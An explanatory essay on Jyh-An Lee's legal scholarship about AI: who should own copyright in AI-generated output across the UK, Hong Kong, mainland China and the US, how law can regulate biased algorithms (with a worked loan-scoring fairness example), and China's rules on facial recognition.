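Under the owner rule, the designer's rights depend mostly on the contract with the host. If the host's terms transfer its rights, the designer has the same rights as under the user rule. If the terms give only an ordinary licence, the designer can print the label but normally can't sue a rival tea company that copies it, and the host may license the same picture to that rival. UK law also requires a signed written document to transfer copyright. No contract with the host helps in a country where the image has no copyright, since there is no right to transfer.

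Matulionyte and Lee accept that the owner rule looks unreasonable for customers like this one, who have no power to negotiate. They considered requiring the owner to control the system as well as own it, but rejected the idea because when a customer runs somebody else's AI, neither side does both, so nobody would own the output. They rely on competition instead, arguing that customers will leave a company that keeps too many rights and go to another.

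### Objections, and the Supreme Court's ruling

Competition has worked much as they predicted. OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, give users whatever rights the company has in the output. But this outcome counts against the rule they chose, because they say a good default should suit most parties and leave the rest to bargain around it. If companies routinely sign their rights over to users, a rule that gave users the rights from the start would need fewer contracts. The argument about access is also weaker now, because companies have opened their systems to hundreds of millions of people while giving away the rights to the output. The companies earn their money from subscriptions and fees, as the Beijing court said in *Feilin*.

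It can also be difficult to determine who owns the AI. Matulionyte and Lee note that software companies usually license their products rather than sell them, so the owner will often be the developer, whose claim to copyright they had criticised. Models that anyone can download pose a harder problem, because the developer might own the copyright in every picture that strangers make on their own computers, unless its licence gave those rights away.

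The article deliberately leaves aside whether AI output should have copyright, assuming that protection is desirable and addressing who should get it. This assumption makes Hilty's doubts important, because if AI companies need no extra incentive, letting the output fall into the public domain is a good result. It is a little surprising that Lee, a scholar of the commons and the legal lead of Creative Commons Hong Kong, counts keeping the output out of the public domain among the advantages of his rule, though he does so only on the assumption that protection is desirable.

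The argument from ownership failed in court when the UK Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on December 20, 2023. Lord Kitchin, who had decided *Nova* as a High Court judge, gave the reasons and the other judges all agreed, according to a 2025 High Court judgment in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Only a person can be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977, and owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to patents on what it produced. The rule that a tree's owner also owns its fruit applies to physical things, not inventions.

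This doesn't defeat the proposal for copyright, but it removes the precedent that inspired it. The court was interpreting a patent statute that has no equivalent of section 9(3). In copyright, Parliament has already decided that a work without a human author can have an owner. It could choose the owner of the machine, but the present test depends on who made the arrangements for the work. A company that pays for a system and runs it might well pass that test, but because of those actions rather than its ownership of the machine. Similarly, the owner of the copyright in a sound recording is normally whoever arranged the recording, even if somebody else owns the studio. English judges would therefore need a new statute before they could apply Matulionyte and Lee's rule as written.

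### The law in the UK, Hong Kong and mainland China

The UK government reviewed section 9(3) in 2021 and 2022 and kept it, saying it was unclear whether repeal would encourage or discourage innovation. It reopened the question in a consultation in December 2024. In a more recent note, *Being Human in the Age of AI*, the London law firm Briffa still treats the provision as part of the law. A business that relies on it for AI output takes a risk because judges have hardly tested it and the government has considered repealing it.

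Section 11(3) of Hong Kong's Copyright Ordinance closely follows the British wording. In a July 2024 consultation paper, the Hong Kong government took the view that the existing provisions already protect AI-generated works and give enough incentive to invest. In February 2025 it proposed to leave them unchanged. *Reviving 'computer-generated works'*, an article on the consultation, disputes the government's reading and raises three concerns, the first of which is what happens if courts apply the provisions literally to generative AI. Lee's questions about arrangements and originality apply equally in Hong Kong, where the government's opinion doesn't bind the courts.

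Mainland China has no such provision, so its courts look for a human author, and since 2023 they have looked mainly at the user. In *Li v Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided on November 27, 2023, a man had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger reused it without permission. The court held that the picture was an original work and that the man was its author, because he had chosen more than 150 prompt terms and adjusted the settings and prompts until he was satisfied. *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025) examines the ruling, and Quinn Emanuel's *Copyrightability of AI-Generated Content in China and the US* (2025) lists it among several decisions that gave copyright to users.

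Chinese courts sometimes reject users' copyright claims. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer couldn't show enough creative input or produce records of how the pictures had been made. That year the Beijing Internet Court also ruled against a user who offered a later re-creation of the process instead of the original records. Users who save their prompts and drafts therefore have a better chance of winning protection in China.

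These rulings support part of Matulionyte and Lee's argument. A test of creative effort is expensive because each dispute requires evidence of how someone made a picture, and buyers can't tell from a picture whether anyone owns it. But the test keeps copyright tied to human creativity and leaves images that took no effort free for everyone to use. An owner rule would give a few companies the first claim to enormous numbers of such images.

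The United States also requires a human author but gives less weight to prompts. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office announced its conclusion that AI output qualifies for copyright only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). The Office considers prompts alone insufficient with current technology, so the user in *Li v Liu* might well have lost in the United States.

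### Lee's public comments and the US Copyright Office citation

In April 2025 Lee gave an interview to the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao* about generative AI and the craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli, according to CUHK LAW's *Prof. Jyh-An LEE was interviewed by Ming Pao regarding copyright issues* (2025). The craze raised the question of whether AI output infringes somebody else's copyright, which is a different problem from the one in his articles. Copyright doesn't protect a general style, so a studio has a stronger claim if a picture reproduces one of its characters, or if the developer copied its films to train the model.

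CUHK LAW lists a citation by the US Copyright Office among Lee's honours. The citation mainly concerns NFTs, the blockchain records that people buy and sell as certificates for digital art, rather than his work on AI authorship. It appears in a report that the Copyright Office and the US Patent and Trademark Office sent to Congress in March 2024, according to CUHK LAW's *Prof. Jyh-An LEE's comments on the regulation of NFTs* (2024). Lee's comments drew mainly on his 2024 article "Unwinding NFTs in the Shadow of IP Law".

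According to the faculty, the USPTO and U.S. Copyright Office adopted Lee's position on three matters in *Non-Fungible Tokens and Intellectual Property* (2024). The first two are that a blockchain can't distinguish possessing an NFT from owning it, and that a person who makes an NFT from an existing physical artwork may infringe its copyright. The third involves AI, but it concerns whether people can patent NFTs they create with AI tools. "Adopted" is probably too strong, because much of the document summarizes what lawyers, companies and scholars told the two offices, with their names in the notes.

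## Regulating biased algorithms and facial recognition

Lee's work on AI outside copyright includes a 2022 article on biased algorithms and a 2024 chapter on facial recognition in China. Both draw on his earlier research about the internet.

Apart from the two publications, Lee's public record on AI regulation is thin. His curriculum vitae lists a talk titled "Legal Implications of the AI Ethics" at City University of Hong Kong on March 19, 2021, and a seat on the advisory board of Hong Kong's Computer Ethics Society since October 2017. He has also been a fellow of a centre for robotics, AI and law at the National University of Singapore since September 2022, and his CUHK Faculty of Law page lists "AI and the Law" as a research interest. None of this shows what he thinks about AI safety or who should pay when an AI system causes harm, so the two publications are a better guide to his views.

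### Algorithmic bias and the New Chicago School

In *Algorithmic Bias and the New Chicago School*, Lee (2022) traced biased decisions by AI systems to two sources, the training data and the design of the model.

Algorithms can reproduce past discrimination reflected in their data. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their prospects, and it systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people. If employers have been reluctant to hire a group, a model that accurately predicts who will find work will give that group low scores.

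An algorithm's design can cause bias even when its data is accurate. American health systems used a program to find the patients who most needed extra care, and its developers designed it to predict medical costs. Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as less needy. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

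The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a further problem, deployment bias, which can arise when people use a system in a setting it wasn't designed for. A regulator who checked only the data and design before release could miss it.

According to Lee, most legal scholars wanted to regulate bias directly, through a right to an explanation or a duty of transparency. Edwards and Veale (2018) had already warned, in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that gives them only the illusion of a remedy. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) similarly notes that some victims lack the money or technical knowledge to act on an explanation. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) points out that the European right to an explanation covers only systems that use personal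 data to make automated decisions about individuals.

Lee proposed adding indirect regulation to direct rules. Using the New Chicago School, Lessig's account of the four constraints on behaviour, he argued that law should also work through architecture, norms and markets. He concluded that effective regulation needs "the right mixture" of direct and indirect regulation. Edwards and Veale had also looked beyond individual rights, to measures such as impact assessments and agencies that act for users, so Lee's main contribution is the framework. His conclusion is too general to dispute, however, and the framework's usefulness depends on what each constraint can do about a particular system.

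### The four constraints and a loan-scoring model

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay, and rejects applicants with low scores. The government worries that the model is unfair to an ethnic minority.

Its most direct option is to give refused applicants a right to know why. American lenders must already give their main reasons for refusing an applicant. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how their data led to a score, and that a bare formula isn't enough. An applicant who learns that she lost points for an unpaid bill can show that she paid it. But she can't tell from her own file whether the model disadvantages her ethnic group, because that pattern appears only across many applications, where an auditor with access to the bank's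 records could find it.

The government could instead change the architecture, by requiring the bank to test the model for bias and to block its release if it fails. Deleting ethnicity from the data isn't enough, since postcodes and job histories can stand in for it. The bank has to compare results between groups, and for that it needs a definition of fairness. Imagine 100 applicants from each group:

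| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 80 | 60 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved, and would repay | 72 | 36 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 8 | 24 |

The model is fair by one measure, because its decisions predict repayment equally well in both groups. In each group, 90% of the people it approves would repay, as would 40% of the people it refuses. But the bank turns away 10% of the majority's reliable borrowers and 40% of the minority's, so the model fails a second measure, which requires those rates to be equal. The bank can't satisfy both measures as long as the groups repay at different rates and the model wrongly refuses some people.

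The bank could lower the passing score for minority applicants, but then it would be treating people differently because of their ethnicity. Xiang (2022) examines whether technical corrections for bias are lawful. Official guidance may not help the bank choose. Bambauer and Zarsky complain that governments have published frameworks on nearly every ethical aspect of AI without settling which of several imperfect scoring tools is fair enough. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* argues that regulators should make companies disclose their algorithms but place no controls on training, because even biased data can contain useful information.

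Professional norms could influence decisions that no inspector sees. A government can support professional codes for data scientists, or protect employees who report a biased model. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* puts some hope in companies' self-regulation and in their employees, because traditional civil rights law is poorly suited to algorithms, though it accepts that self-regulation may not always solve the problem. At the bank, an analyst who noticed the 24 wrongly refused applicants might object to releasing the model, but her manager could overrule her. An industry may also develop norms that serve its own interests. Katyal (2022), writing about the internet after decades of weak regulation, asks who wins and who loses when technological norms develop without clear legal limits.

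The bank already has some market incentive to improve, because a rival could win those 24 people as customers. But a rival that buys the same credit data will probably make the same mistakes. The law can strengthen the incentive by making bias more expensive. For example, a government could keep its own accounts only at banks that pass an audit. *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* proposes a liability rule that rewards developers who invest in making their systems explainable.

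Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, has a more basic objection to relying on profit. He argues that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from maximising profit. A bank could therefore count as unbiased while its decisions left a poor group worse off. He would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, between and within groups.

Indirect regulation can also hide who is responsible, as Lessig warned. Suppose a software company sets the passing score to meet an industry standard that a ministry has encouraged. The bank can blame the software company, the software company can point to the standard, and the ministry can say it ordered nothing. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. The bias might lie in a credit agency's records while the law holds the bank responsible for relying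 on them. Indirect measures work better alongside a direct rule that makes a specific party responsible for the result, which supports Lee's case for combining the two.

### AI rules since the article

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines several of these methods. It classes most systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Architectural requirements oblige developers of these systems to examine the training data for bias and to design the systems so that a person can oversee them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, the kind of direct rule that most scholars favoured when Lee wrote. The main duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

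American legislators have mostly used other categories. In the *Harvard Law Review*, *Developments in the Law* examined 75 proposed and enacted federal and state bills against discrimination by AI, and found four main methods: banning a use, regulating the process, regulating the inputs and regulating the outputs. Rules on process and inputs come closest to Lee's architectural route. None of the four relies mainly on norms or prices, although in practice the United States has left much to norms. A February 2025 paper from the Hong Kong Legislative Council noted that the United States relied more on self-regulation and voluntary standards, and that few places besides the EU and mainland China had laws covering AI risks as a whole.

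In early 2026 the Hong Kong government repeated that it would regulate AI mainly through existing rules, such as those on personal data, finance and consumer protection, according to Wu and Fu in *Hong Kong’s emerging AI governance framework*. The law firm HSF Kramer includes anti-discrimination law among the rules that apply to AI by default. A borrower could therefore complain of discrimination, but Hong Kong has no AI statute that requires a bank to test its model before using it.

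This may change. On December 2, 2026, the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, said that since March officials had done an initial review of more than 600 laws, and that the government was considering new legislation or amendments, according to Eastmoney. His department will also study liability for accidents and damage involving AI products. On the mainland, the State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify* (Zhang, 2026).

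### Facial recognition in China

China's government also uses AI to regulate people. A gate that opens only for a registered face is architecture in Lessig's sense, much like the internet filters that Lee had studied. Lee and Peng Zhou examined the law on facial recognition technology (FRT) in *FRT Regulation in China*. The chapter appeared in March 2024 in *The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State*, which Rita Matulionyte, Lee's co-author on AI and copyright, edited with Monika Zalnieriute.

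Lee and Zhou describe the rules that China built quickly from 2020. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, covers biometric data and generally requires informed consent to the use of personal information. That August, an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court restricted facial recognition in places such as hotels, shopping malls and airports, and let people seek damages and injunctions. In November, the Personal Information Protection Law classed facial data as sensitive. Anyone who processes it normally needs separate consent, which a parent must give if the child is under fourteen.

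These rules have exceptions for public security, and Lee and Zhou's main criticism is that "public security" has no clear limit. Their best example is hotel check-in, where the court's interpretation restricts face scans, but some local governments have told hotels to scan guests' faces and compare them with a police database to enforce real-name registration. The privacy law lets organisations process data without consent to meet a legal obligation, so a local government can get around the consent requirement by creating such an obligation.

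Companies and state agencies also face different penalties. A company that misuses facial data may have to compensate the victims and face administrative penalties. Lee and Zhou find that state agencies face only administrative liability, which depends on the government correcting itself. In 2022, for instance, officials in Henan province tampered with people's Covid health codes to keep them from recovering money from troubled banks. The officials received administrative and Communist Party discipline.

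Lee and Zhou compare two challenges by law professors. Guo Bing sued Hangzhou Safari Park in 2019 because it began requiring facial recognition at its entrance after he had bought an annual pass. The first court found only a breach of contract, since he had agreed to have his photograph taken when he bought the pass. In April 2021 an appeal court also held the park liable for using his facial data without consent, but did not accept his argument that the park's facial recognition was illegal in itself.

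The other professor, Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua University, objected in 2019 to a plan to use facial recognition to sort Beijing subway passengers at security checks. She argued that the transit agency should have held a public hearing and that the system treated every passenger as a potential criminal. Soon after, she lost access to her account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The agency delayed the plan for nearly two years, then introduced the system at several stations in 2022. Passengers who registered their names and faces could use an express pass.

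The comparison is weaker than Lee and Zhou suggest. Guo sued a business over a contract, whereas Lao criticised a public body in print, and the agency did make its system voluntary. The differences in the written law are stronger evidence that China treats the state and private companies unequally.

Lee and Zhou give three reasons for this inequality. First, Chinese human rights doctrine treats rights as coming from the state, so those rights are a weak defence against it. Second, facial recognition is the most efficient way to enforce real-name registration, and since 2019 people have had to scan their faces when they buy a SIM card. Third, the government has invested too much in facial recognition to abandon it easily. One project in Fujian province could hold more than 2.5 billion facial images at a time. CSET's *Designing Alternatives to China’s Surveillance State* describes the system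 as a combination of automated and manual methods.

The first explanation is the hardest to test, because governments with a different philosophy of rights also make exceptions for security. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, the police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Chinese exception that Lee and Zhou criticise has no such list of purposes.

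China issued more detailed rules after the chapter came out. In 2024 the Shanghai police told hotels not to force face scans on guests who had shown valid identity documents. National measures on facial recognition took effect on June 1, 2025. An organisation may no longer make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. It must assess the privacy risks before using facial recognition, and register with the authorities once it stores the facial data of 100,000 people. The measures also ban facial recognition equipment in private areas such as hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms.

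Guo would have had a stronger case under these measures, because the park could have checked his pass in another way. Lao would have gained less, because the measures still allow facial recognition in public places where public security requires it, other state rules on identity checks override them, and they do not change the lighter liability of state agencies.
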